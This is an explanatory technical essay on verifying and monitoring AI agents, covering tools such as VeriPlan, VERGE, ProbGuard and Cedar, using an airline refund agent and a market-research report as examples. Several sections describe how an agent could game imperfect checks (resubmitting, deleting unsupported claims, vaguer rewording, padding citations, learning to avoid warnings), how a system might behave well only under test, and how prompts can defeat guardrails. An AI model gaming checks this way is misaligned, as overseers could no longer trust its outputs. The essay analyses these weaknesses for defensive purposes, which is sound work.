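
*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is for making everyday plans, such as a week's schedule or a dinner with several dishes. GPT-4 writes a plan and extracts rules from the user's request. The user confirms the rules and sets a slider for how strict each one is. A model checker then tests the plan against the rules, and GPT-4 has up to three attempts before the user has to adjust them.

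These plans are simple sequences without branches, so they avoid most of the state explosion. The translation is the weak point. VeriPlan has to translate both the rules and the finished plan into the model checker's language, whereas Soteria's agent writes its plan in a language that the verifier can read. Lee and colleagues translate the rule that meatballs can't be cooked until the ingredients are mixed as

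$$G\,(\neg\text{brown}\; U\; \text{mix})$$

Because of the $G$, the part in brackets must also hold when the cook browns the meatballs. At that moment "¬brown" is false, so "mix" would have to be true. A cook who finishes mixing and then starts browning breaks the rule, unless "mix" stays true after the mixing is done. Removing the $G$ gives the intended order. The user would probably not notice the error, because she reviews a language model's English translation of the formula.

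Lowering a rule's slider makes the checker less likely to test that rule, so a plan that breaks it can still count as valid. This is reasonable for a preference such as "coffee before writing" but not for a policy such as a refund limit. Participants in a 12-person study rated plan quality and their own satisfaction higher with VeriPlan than without its checking and control features. These ratings don't establish that more of the plans were correct.

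### When there is no full plan to verify

An agent can plan a cancellation in advance because the procedure is known, but a plan for finding a booking that a customer says has disappeared would be mostly guesswork, because each lookup determines what to check next. Soteria also forbids plans that loop back to an earlier state, so an agent can't write "keep searching until you find the cause". Because customers change their minds, Soteria plans again at every turn. Each verification starts with empty call logs, so a limit that spans several turns, such as $1,000 in refunds per day, still depends on the monitor. Agentproof similarly has to recheck a graph after each change made while the agent runs.

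Dantas and colleagues rank the safety of whole plans among the field's most important open problems. Until a better solution exists, the airline can verify the parts of a task that it knows in advance. The agent could freely use read-only tools to search for the missing booking. To cancel, rebook or refund, it would have to use a verified sub-plan that repeats the necessary checks.

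## Handling open-ended tasks

The airline's policy defines which cancellations are correct, but no similar rules define a correct market report. Suppose the airline asks an agent to research a possible route between two cities. The agent returns ten pages of figures and quotations and recommends starting daily flights. Programs can check many of the details, but they can't determine whether the airline should follow the recommendation.

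### What a program can check in a market report

As with the cancellation request, it helps to split the report into separate conditions.

| Content of the report | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Three airlines carried 234,000, 140,400 and 93,600 passengers in 2025, or 468,000 in total | Add the figures | Whether the source counted correctly |
| Traffic has grown 160% since 2021 | Recalculate it from the airport's own table | Whether 2021 is a fair starting point |
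| The airport's annual report contains the words "demand has never been stronger" | Search the document | Whether the surrounding text changes the meaning |
| Every source is less than a year old | Compare the dates | Whether a newer source contradicts them |
| The summary and the main text give the same figures | Extract and compare them | Whether both repeat the same error |

*VeriFin* (2026) automates such checks for figures from company accounts. A language model interprets the question and proposes the figures and calculation to use. The system compares the proposal with the companies' filings, including the machine-readable calculation rules attached to them. The solver Z3 then tests whether the agent's number is consistent with the result. If the filings don't provide enough support, the system abstains. The system works out the inputs independently of the agent's answer, so the agent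 can't supply both the number and the evidence for it.

No program can decide in this way whether the report covers what matters to the airline, makes a sensible recommendation or omits an important fact.

### How a correct report can mislead

Every item in the table can pass even if the report is misleading. Suppose the airport's table lists 520,000 passengers for 2019, 180,000 for 2021, when the pandemic restricted travel, and 468,000 for 2025. Traffic has indeed grown by 160% since 2021, but it is still 10% below its 2019 level. The full sentence in the annual report could be "Summer demand has never been stronger, but every airline on the route loses money in winter." The agent's quotation would still match the source word for word. The report may also fail to mention that a high-speed railway between the two cities opens next spring.

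Checks on individual claims can't detect such an omission. Let $S$ be the sources and $R$ the set of claims in the report. If the checker requires every claim to follow from the sources, then

$$\big(\forall r \in R:\; S \models r\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall r \in R':\; S \models r\big) \quad \text{for every } R' \subseteq R$$

A report that passes the checker will still pass if the agent deletes claims from it. An agent that has trouble supporting a paragraph about the railway can therefore satisfy the checker by deleting that paragraph.

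The airline can require a section on competing transport, and a program can confirm that the section exists. This check catches omissions that somebody anticipated. To find other omissions, the airline needs a person who knows the market.

### Sending some claims to a solver and others to judges

Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, combine a solver with language-model judges. A language model splits an answer into single claims and assigns each to one of six types. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to Z3. Commonsense, vague and probabilistic claims go to several judges, whose votes count in proportion to their stated confidence. In the market report, the solver would receive the passenger total, while the judges would receive "business travellers will value a morning departure". (*VeryTrace* (2026) divides the steps of a model's reasoning similarly, with mechanical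 checks for quantities and model audits for the rest.)

The model writes three formulas for each claim that goes to the solver, and at least two must be logically equivalent, much as in ARc. Z3 then determines whether the claim contradicts the source material, follows from it, or is merely possible. If the formula has a syntax error or the solver times out, the claim goes to the judges instead.

When a claim contradicts the sources, VERGE looks for a *minimal correction set*, a set of conditions whose removal restores consistency and that includes no unnecessary ones. For example, the agent might write that traffic reached 468,000 and now exceeds its 2019 level. Removing the second condition is enough to restore consistency, so the agent gets feedback to revise only that part.

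VERGE gives each claim a score: 1.0 if the solver proves it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if the solver finds it possible, and 0 if it contradicts the sources. With $\bar{S}$ for the average and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, the score for the whole answer is

$$\bar{S} \cdot \max\left(0.5,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\bar{S} + 0.01}\right)$$

VERGE accepts an answer if it scores at least 0.75 and its claims are consistent with each other. The second factor in the score penalizes unevenness among the claims' scores, so proving a claim can lower the total. If the judges support all ten claims in a report, it scores 0.90. If the solver then proves one of them, the average rises to 0.91, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.03 and the total falls to 0.88. The airline should therefore check which claims the solver proved instead of relying on the total.

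Singh and colleagues tested the system on six sets of questions with known answers. The table shows the system's accuracy with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and its accuracy when every claim went to the solver and when every claim went to the judges.

| Test | Both | Solver only | Judges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 91.0% | 90.9% | 70.2% |
| ProofWriter (simple rules) | 89.9% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
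| AR-LSAT (law school admission) | 91.7% | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| FOLIO (logic in natural English) | 84.7% | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 58.9% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30.5% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

The solver made a large difference on puzzles with fixed rules. Choosing a method for each claim mattered most on the expert questions, where translating every claim into logic halved the accuracy.

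The improvement over ordinary prompting is harder to judge. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 32.0% on FOLIO when it reasoned in text, whereas all five models that Ganguly and colleagues tested on it exceeded 90% that way, so the baseline looks unusually weak. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote valid solver code only about 30% of the time, yet with VERGE it reached 89.2% on FOLIO, more than the larger model, so much of its gain probably came from the judges and repeated revision.

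A language model also assigns the claims to types, so this step can make mistakes. In a test with 54 claims, the model classified 94% correctly and sent only one of 32 unsuitable claims to the solver. It did much better than the models that Rhodes tested on a credit agent's rules, but 54 claims is a small test.

If the translation is right, a proof from VERGE means that the claim follows from the source material. Singh and colleagues warn that a mistranslation can produce "verified hallucinations". Approval of the other claims means only that several models agreed. Neither method would reveal the missing railway if the supplied sources don't mention it.

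### Learning checks from labelled examples

The airline's analysts may recognize a good report without being able to define one. If they label enough past reports as good or bad, a program can search for checks that reproduce their labels. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka designed AutoPyVerifier, which learned the checks for competition mathematics, to run this kind of search for any task with labelled outputs.

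A language model first proposes several small sets of Python checks. The system measures how well each set matches the labels and picks one to improve, favouring sets that are accurate, small and little explored. The model receives examples that this set wrongly accepted or rejected, diagnoses the problem and writes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the system returns the most accurate set. In the experiments, this set contained one to six checks.

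The search often improved the checks a lot. On a test of multi-step tool calls, it raised the F1 score of Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks from 55.6 to 96.4. But when Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the same checks to another model's outputs, they scored 74.3. GPT-5.4's checks fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than its first draft of the checks scored on those outputs. Checks for instruction-following transferred better. Gemini's best set scored 81.5 on the original outputs and 79.5 on the new ones.

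Even these scores may be too optimistic. The first figure in each pair comes from the same labelled outputs that guided the search, and the second from a different model's answers to the same problems, so neither measures how well the checks would work on new problems. The checks are deterministic, but a language model extracts the data they use, such as the final answer or the list of citations, so the same report could pass on one run and fail on another.

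Format checks were the most common type, and their share grew during the search. For market reports, the system might find that good ones cite at least eight sources and include a section on risks. A report that passes these checks resembles the ones analysts liked, which is useful for sorting many reports but doesn't establish that any particular one is sound.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

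Sometimes the bad event can be defined exactly, but it is uncertain whether the agent's behaviour will lead to it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Most runtime monitors react when a violation is imminent or has already happened, but ProbGuard estimates the risk earlier, while the robot still has time to return.

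A developer chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard records runs of the agent and counts how often one state follows another. In one example, 31 of 184 moves from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to the stove being on, a probability of about 17%. The household version adds one to the count of every possible move so that unobserved moves don't get a probability of zero. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

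To see how the prediction works, suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely with probability 0.8 and leaves the room with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks the rule. If $p$ is the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and $q$ the probability from outside, then

$$p = 0.8 + 0.2q, \qquad q = 0.7p$$

which gives $p \approx 0.93$ and $q \approx 0.65$. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor lets the robot work in the kitchen but intervenes as soon as it leaves. ProbGuard uses PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, to solve larger versions of this problem.

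The researchers tested two monitor responses on a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini: stopping the robot and adding a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

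Warnings reduced unsafe outcomes by about 65% and modestly reduced the number of completed tasks, but roughly one task in seven still ended unsafely. Stopping the robot at the same threshold was safer, mostly because the robot then rarely completed a task.

ProbGuard also monitored simulated self-driving cars. Its longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, with a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms and warned of the same collision 12.57 seconds ahead, but it warned of another collision only a third of a second ahead.

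The method can come with a statistical guarantee. If $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability of staying safe and $p$ the true one, enough recorded runs ensure that

$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \le 0.1\big) \ge 0.95$$

The researchers calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs for this guarantee, and that driving needs 185 to 1,016 for a weaker version. They used only 30 runs per scenario, so their results show that the warnings can be useful, but the guarantee doesn't apply. More runs also wouldn't correct a poor choice of states. For example, if the danger depends on how much water is left in the pot and no state records that, the estimates can still be wrong.

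For the market report, ProbGuard could at best predict an exactly defined event, such as the agent copying a figure without recording its source. It can't predict that a report will be misleading unless somebody first defines "misleading".

### Optimizing against an imperfect check

An imperfect check becomes less reliable when an agent has many chances to pass it. Suppose a check approves 95% of good reports and 30% of misleading ones. The airline asks for 1,000 reports, and on 200 of the topics the agent can only produce misleading ones. If the agent gets one attempt at each report, the check approves 760 good reports and 60 misleading ones, so about 7% of approved reports are misleading.

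Now suppose the agent rewrites each rejected report, up to five attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a misleading report passes at least once is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

The check then approves nearly all 800 good reports and about 166 misleading ones, so about 17% of approved reports are misleading, although the check itself hasn't changed. By contrast, repeated attempts don't make an exact check on a passenger total less reliable, because a total that matches on the fifth attempt is still correct.

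An agent that learns from the feedback can do worse than these random attempts. With VERGE, the claim that traffic exceeds its 2019 level contradicts the sources and scores 0. If the agent writes "traffic has recovered strongly" instead, the claim may go to the judges and score 0.9. If learned checks count citations, the agent can add irrelevant ones. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using their checks as part of the reward for training models, which would give models an incentive to exploit the checks over many thousands of attempts.

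ProbGuard has a related weakness because it learns from runs recorded before deployment. If a developer later trains the agent to avoid warnings, its behaviour will no longer match those runs. The agent may also reach an unsafe outcome through situations that ProbGuard's chosen states don't distinguish.

### Whether proofs can cover the physical world

To guarantee that the market report won't mislead the airline's managers, a verifier would need a model of how they will read it and what they will do. Some researchers think formal methods can eventually cover such effects.

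In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that computer chips should run AI programs only with a proof that the programs are safe, and that DNA synthesis machines should require a safety proof before making anything. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe the approach as having three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The result might be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

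This approach is most useful when the AI system or its users may be cleverer than the people testing it. Tests cover only the attacks somebody tried, and a capable system might behave well only when it recognizes a test. A proof covers every case in the formal model, including attacks nobody has thought of. As with Lean, the proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes software that examined a neural network that had learned to add numbers, extracted its method as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the method works for all numbers. He calls this a toy example but thinks the approach can extend much further. He also argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, as drugs without such limits are.

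Critics answer that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can make the symbols match the world closely enough. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier would need to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The verifier would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. When scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the whole, the data came to 1.4 petabytes. A proof about the design of a DNA machine also doesn't show that the machine was built to that design, so somebody has to keep inspecting it.

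Social effects may be even harder to model. A genuine photograph can mislead when it appears out of context, so the verifier would have to predict who will see it and where.

Defenders reply that engineers can design new systems to make proofs feasible, so nobody needs to verify today's systems as they are. Physics and engineering already have precise models of many materials and machines, and AI may make such models much faster to build. Some defenders also have the narrower aim of securing software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI.

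The narrower aim is much more plausible, but even in software it is easier to prove that a program works than that it is harmless. Proving that a program never reads past the end of a list involves only that program, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a specification of that database too. Engineers could prove that the control software of a DNA machine accepts only sequences on an approved list, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences are safe. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

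Since then, AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, as OpenAI's mathematical results in Lean show. There is much less evidence of progress on world models. Dantas and colleagues searched research up to May 2026 and found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

ProbGuard is a small version of what Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Its Markov chain is the world model, "never reach an unsafe state" is the specification, and PRISM is the verifier. PRISM's calculations are the most reliable part. Even in a simulated kitchen, the weak points are the choice of states and the small number of recorded runs, as the critics would expect. For now, the critics have the better case on physical and social effects, while the defenders have the better case on software and parts of hardware.

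### Whether a prompt can defeat every guardrail

Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports a 2026 argument that seems to threaten even narrow guarantees. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof, building on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI system disregard them. The proof doesn't show how to find such a prompt, but attackers have unlimited ways to disguise a harmful request in ordinary language. Vassilev recommends searching for these prompts continuously, updating the guardrails after each discovery and preparing to limit the damage. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than the attackers have.

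Gödel's result applies only to theories that can express enough arithmetic, although Help Net Security describes it as covering any theory built from a finite set of statements. Presburger arithmetic is too weak for the result to apply, and it is both consistent and complete. So whether an argument of this kind applies to a set of rules depends on what the rules can express.

A monitor that limits refunds to $1,000 only compares two numbers. If an attacker persuades the agent to propose a $5,000 refund, the guardrails inside the model have failed, as Vassilev predicts. But the monitor still blocks the refund if every payment has to go through it.

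A prompt can still cause harm within the rules. It might lead the agent to pay an undeserved refund of $900, or mislead a language model that extracts the reason for a cancellation from the conversation. Vassilev's argument also applies again when a tool accepts free text. A monitor can require an email to go to the customer's own address, but it has to interpret language to decide whether the message is harmful. The market report is almost entirely free text.

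## Testing a checker before relying on it

Even a monitor that only compares a refund with a limit can approve a refund over that limit. If somebody enters the $1,000 limit as 100,000 cents and the amounts arrive in dollars, a refund of $5,000 passes. Before the airline relies on a checker, it should test every part of the trusted base, decide what happens when the checker returns no verdict, and measure the results on its own cases.

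### Testing each part of the trusted base

| Part | How it fails | How the failure shows | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | It omits a ground for cancelling or gives a word the wrong meaning. | Employees keep overturning the same kind of verdict. | A person decides test cases from the policy, and the cases must also catch deliberate errors in the formula. |
| Translator | It turns a message into the formula for a different claim. | The checker returns a normal verdict on a claim that nobody made. | Translate sentences whose correct formulas are known. |
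| Supplied facts | A record is late, missing or under the agent's control. | The verdict fits the log but not the real booking. | Change and delete each fact in turn, and have the agent assert a false one. |
| Solver or kernel | It returns a wrong answer or crashes. | Two solvers disagree, or a proof fails an independent check. | Run a second solver, and check proofs with a separate program. |
| Tool model | The tool does more or less than its contract states. | The database doesn't match the trace. | Run the tool on a copy of the database and compare the whole copy before and after. |
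| No bypass | The agent reaches the payment system directly, or calls go through when the monitor is down. | The bank shows a payment without a matching approval. | Try to pay with the agent's own credentials, then switch the monitor off and try again. |

The airline should also check its tests by introducing each failure deliberately and confirming that the test detects it. For the translator, pairs of messages that differ in one word work well, such as "You can cancel if you are insured" and "You can cancel only if you are insured". If both produce the same formula, the translator has lost the word "only".

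Many of these failures end in an ordinary approval that nobody has a reason to look at, so it is worth comparing the bank's payments with the monitor's log every day. The comparison should cover amounts and recipients, because an approval for $40 doesn't justify a payment of $400. A new model, policy or tool version can break any part of the trusted base, so the airline should repeat the tests after every such change.

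### Wrong answers from solvers

SMT solvers are large programs that contain bugs. Researchers search for these bugs by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues tested seven mature solvers and found 29 previously unknown critical bugs, the kind that can produce a wrong verdict. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) gives an example in which Z3 returned "sat" for a formula that no values satisfy. Z3's main developer fixed the bug promptly. *Once4All* (2025) fuzzes the latest development versions of Z3 and another solver, cvc5.

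Whether a false "sat" or a false "unsat" is dangerous depends on the query. When a checker tests a claim by adding its negation, "unsat" means approval, so a false "unsat" lets a wrong claim through. Agent-C checks whether some continuation of the trace satisfies the rules and allows the call on "sat", so a false "sat" lets through a call that should be blocked.

The remedy is to check the evidence a solver gives for its answer. If the answer is "sat", this means substituting the solver's values into the formula to confirm that they satisfy it. If the answer is "unsat", it means having a small separate program check the solver's proof. Several SMT solvers can produce such proofs, though not for every kind of formula. Without a proof, a second solver is a useful but weaker safeguard, because both solvers could make the same error.

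Solver bugs should still come fairly low on the airline's list. Before the fuzzing campaigns began, users had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in Z3 between April 2015 and October 2019, and fewer than 50 in CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, over nine years. GPT-4o, by comparison, wrote the wrong formal problem in about three quarters of the *Planetarium* tasks. But applications that used the solvers had exposed nearly all of the reported solver bugs, so the airline can't dismiss them as a product of artificial inputs.

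### Comparing production code with a proven model

A checker's own code can also be wrong. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon Web Services tested the engine behind its policy language. The team wrote a simple version of the engine in 1,673 lines of Lean and proved properties of it in another 5,714. They proved, for example, that a matching "forbid" policy always leads to a refusal, that the order of the policies makes no difference, and that every evaluation finishes. The production version is a separate program of 15,693 lines of Rust.

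Working on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before they take effect. One made it run forever on certain inputs. Random testing hadn't found that bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

To check that the production code behaves like the model, the team runs both on millions of generated policies and requests and compares the results. This and direct tests of the Rust code found another 21 bugs. Some were in the model, which wrongly rejected the valid IP address "::", for example. The model and the production code also measured the length of a text differently, and the team decided to drop the length feature from the language.

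Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the method missed. The most worrying was an error in the production version of `in`, the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group. The tests never generated an input that triggered it. Good inputs were hard to generate in general. Even when the tests ran every line of the code, 35.5% of the conditions in one set of generated policies were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that to 9.7%.

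The proofs in *Cedar* (2024) cover the Lean model, and the evidence for the production code comes from testing. According to the team, tools for verifying Rust directly couldn't yet handle code like theirs. The paper also describes a verified compiler that translates policies into formulas for a solver, which leaves one less step to take on trust.

The airline could test its cancellation gate the same way, by writing the rule a second time as simply as possible and comparing the two programs on random bookings. Suppose one program allows a cancellation at exactly 1,440 minutes and the other doesn't. If booking ages are spread evenly over a week and the other facts are equally random, only about one booking in 80,000 would reveal the difference. A test with a thousand bookings would almost certainly miss it, but a million bookings should include about twelve that reveal it.

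### When the checker has no verdict

A solver may time out or return "unknown", and a record may lack a value that a rule needs. The airline should trigger each of these cases in testing, because the result can be surprising. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, but it skips a policy that it can't evaluate, even a "forbid". If data needed by a "forbid" policy are missing, Cedar can therefore allow a request that another policy permits.

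Take the policy that forbids refunds above $1,000. If a request arrives without an amount, the comparison fails with an error, and Cedar decides as if the policy didn't exist. The policy that permits refunds to customers with a confirmed identity still applies, so Cedar allows the refund. Its designers chose this behaviour because otherwise one faulty policy, added to a hundred that work, could suddenly block every request. That is a sensible concern for a large application, but it is a poor default for a payment limit. The airline can rewrite the policy so that a missing amount leads to a refusal:

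```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has amount && context.amount <= 1000 };
```

Cedar also reports which policies caused errors, and the blog One Cloud Please suggests that developers consider overriding an "allow" when there are errors. But a spelling mistake can disable a policy without causing an error. For example, a "forbid" policy about the type `Uzer` instead of `User` never matches a request, so it forbids nothing. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes by comparing policies with a *schema*, a list of the permitted types and fields.

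If the checker times out or returns "unknown", the airline can allow one retry with a longer limit and then hold the request for an employee. The log should record "no verdict" separately from "forbidden", or the agent may tell the customer that the policy forbids something it allows. The customer also mustn't lose out because of the delay. If she asks to cancel 23 hours after booking and an employee answers the next day, the airline should apply the 24-hour rule based on when she asked.

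Some systems continue even when verification is incomplete. When Soteria, by He and colleagues, falls back on a partly verified plan, it lists the unverified rules as warnings in the agent's prompt. This is defensible only because a monitor still checks every call.

A checker that refuses by default can reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares two checkers on a small model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker approved no wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones, while a language-model judge approved 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones. The rule-based checker made fewer errors of both kinds, but some of its rejections were avoidable. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the expected answer was written as the equal fraction 448/15625. Comparing values instead of text would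 have fixed that.

### How many approvals are correct

The airline also needs to know how far it can trust an approval, which depends on the answers that the checker receives as well as on the checker. Let $r$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that the checker approves, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it approves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the share of approvals that are correct in this form:

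$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,f}$$

In the main test of ARc, Amazon's policy checker, $t$ was 14.9% and $f$ was 1.8%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 answers.

| Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,341 of 9,000 | 18 of 1,000 | 98.7% |
| 67%, as in ARc's test | 998 of 6,700 | 59 of 3,300 | 94.4% |
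| 20% | 298 of 2,000 | 144 of 8,000 | 67.4% |

The same checker's approvals are almost always correct in the first row but wrong about a third of the time in the last. The airline could end up in the last row without noticing, for instance by sending the checker only answers that employees already doubt. For 99% of approvals to be correct in that row, the checker could approve only about 0.04% of wrong answers. The calculation assumes that $t$ and $f$ stay the same, although doubtful answers are probably harder to check.

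In the first row, the checker also withholds approval from 7,659 correct answers. If an employee spends three minutes on each, that takes about 383 hours.

The same arithmetic applies to alarms about rare events. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of the alarms from the best independent tool are right. For the tools that raise alarms most readily, under 3% are right, even though these tools detect at least 87% of the invented citations. A monitor that looks for a rare kind of refund fraud would have the same problem unless it almost never blocked an honest request.

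### What a test without errors shows

After people had vetted ARc's version of Ryanair's refund policy, it approved none of the 18 test items that weren't valid. To see how much this establishes, suppose the true rate of wrong approvals is $p$ and the items are independent. The chance of seeing no wrong approvals is then $(1-p)^{18}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{18} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.153$$

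A checker that wrongly approves 15% of invalid items would pass this test one time in twenty, so the test rules out only error rates above 15% at 95% confidence. The vetted version approved 45.5% of valid items. If it also approved 15% of invalid items, and only 20% of the answers it checked were valid, 43% of its approvals would be correct.

To show that the checker approves less than 1% of wrong answers, the airline needs to test it on 299 wrong answers and find that it approves none of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 wrong answers, again with none approved. Right answers don't count towards these numbers. Repeated runs and slight rewordings of the same answer don't count either, since they tend to succeed or fail together. The airline should also keep the test answers away from anyone who is still revising the policy model.

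### Safe success rate

A monitor can have excellent figures for blocked calls while customers get nothing they need. The *safe success rate* counts the tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. Sah and colleagues define it for $n$ tasks as

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise, and $V_i$ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule and 0 otherwise.

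The share of violations that a monitor blocks can be misleading because it is measured per call rather than per task. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden refund four times and the monitor blocks only the first three. The monitor has stopped 75% of the violations, but the airline has still paid the refund. Sah and colleagues count interceptions per proposal, so an agent that keeps repeating a blocked proposal makes the monitor look more successful.

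To find out whether the checker helps, the airline should run the same tasks with and without it. It should count tool errors separately, or it may wrongly attribute them to the checker. In Sah and colleagues' study, conversations with only tool errors succeeded 13.1% of the time, even less often than those with only rejections. Conversations with both succeeded 7.7% of the time.

The safe success rate also has weaknesses. When the correct outcome is a refusal, an agent that does nothing counts as successful. The rate also treats a skipped confirmation the same as a fraudulent refund, so serious violations should be counted separately. Finally, the audit has to cover rules that the monitor doesn't enforce, which Soteria's count of violations left out.

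To combine the criteria, Dantas and colleagues propose that a buyer first set a maximum delay and a minimum *coverage*, the share of its safety rules that the system's language can express. The buyer then picks the system with the highest safe success rate among those that meet both limits. None of the 38 studies in their survey reports all three figures consistently enough to apply this method, so the airline would have to collect them itself.

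### How strong the published evidence is

The survey by Dantas and colleagues is a systematic review, so they fixed the search terms and selection criteria before they began. They searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records, read 47 papers in full and kept 38, of which 23 had passed peer review. They could not pool the results because the studies' tasks and measures differed too much.

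They then rated the evidence for nine principal claims with GRADE, a method from clinical research. Each claim started at "high" and lost one level for each of four possible problems it had: weak study design, conflicting results, narrow test conditions, and too little data. Seven of the nine ended at "very low", the lowest level. These seven include the 100% conformance of runtime enforcement, ProbGuard's early warnings without false alarms, and Agentproof's quick detection of structural defects. A "very low" rating means that more research will probably change a claim's figure substantially, not that the claim is false. An airline should therefore expect its own results to differ from the published ones.

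The other two claims reached "moderate". One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark. The other is that over 90% of language models' translations into temporal logic are grammatically correct, which doesn't show that they have the right meaning.

Even these ratings may be too high. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", and Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that readers who prefer that starting point should lower every rating by one level. The team also couldn't assess whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

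The selection of studies is another weakness. One person screened the papers, nobody registered the protocol in advance, and the individual screening records no longer exist. In September 2026, three of the researchers repeated the search and screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they found ten suitable papers that the review had missed. They also judged three of the included studies out of scope, because those studies translate language into logic without involving an agent. All three are part of the evidence for the "moderate" claim about grammar.

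One of the review's "very low" claims, "Enforcement reduces SSR", also conflicts with the study it is based on. Sah and colleagues found that the safe success rate (SSR) was never lower with a verifier than without one.
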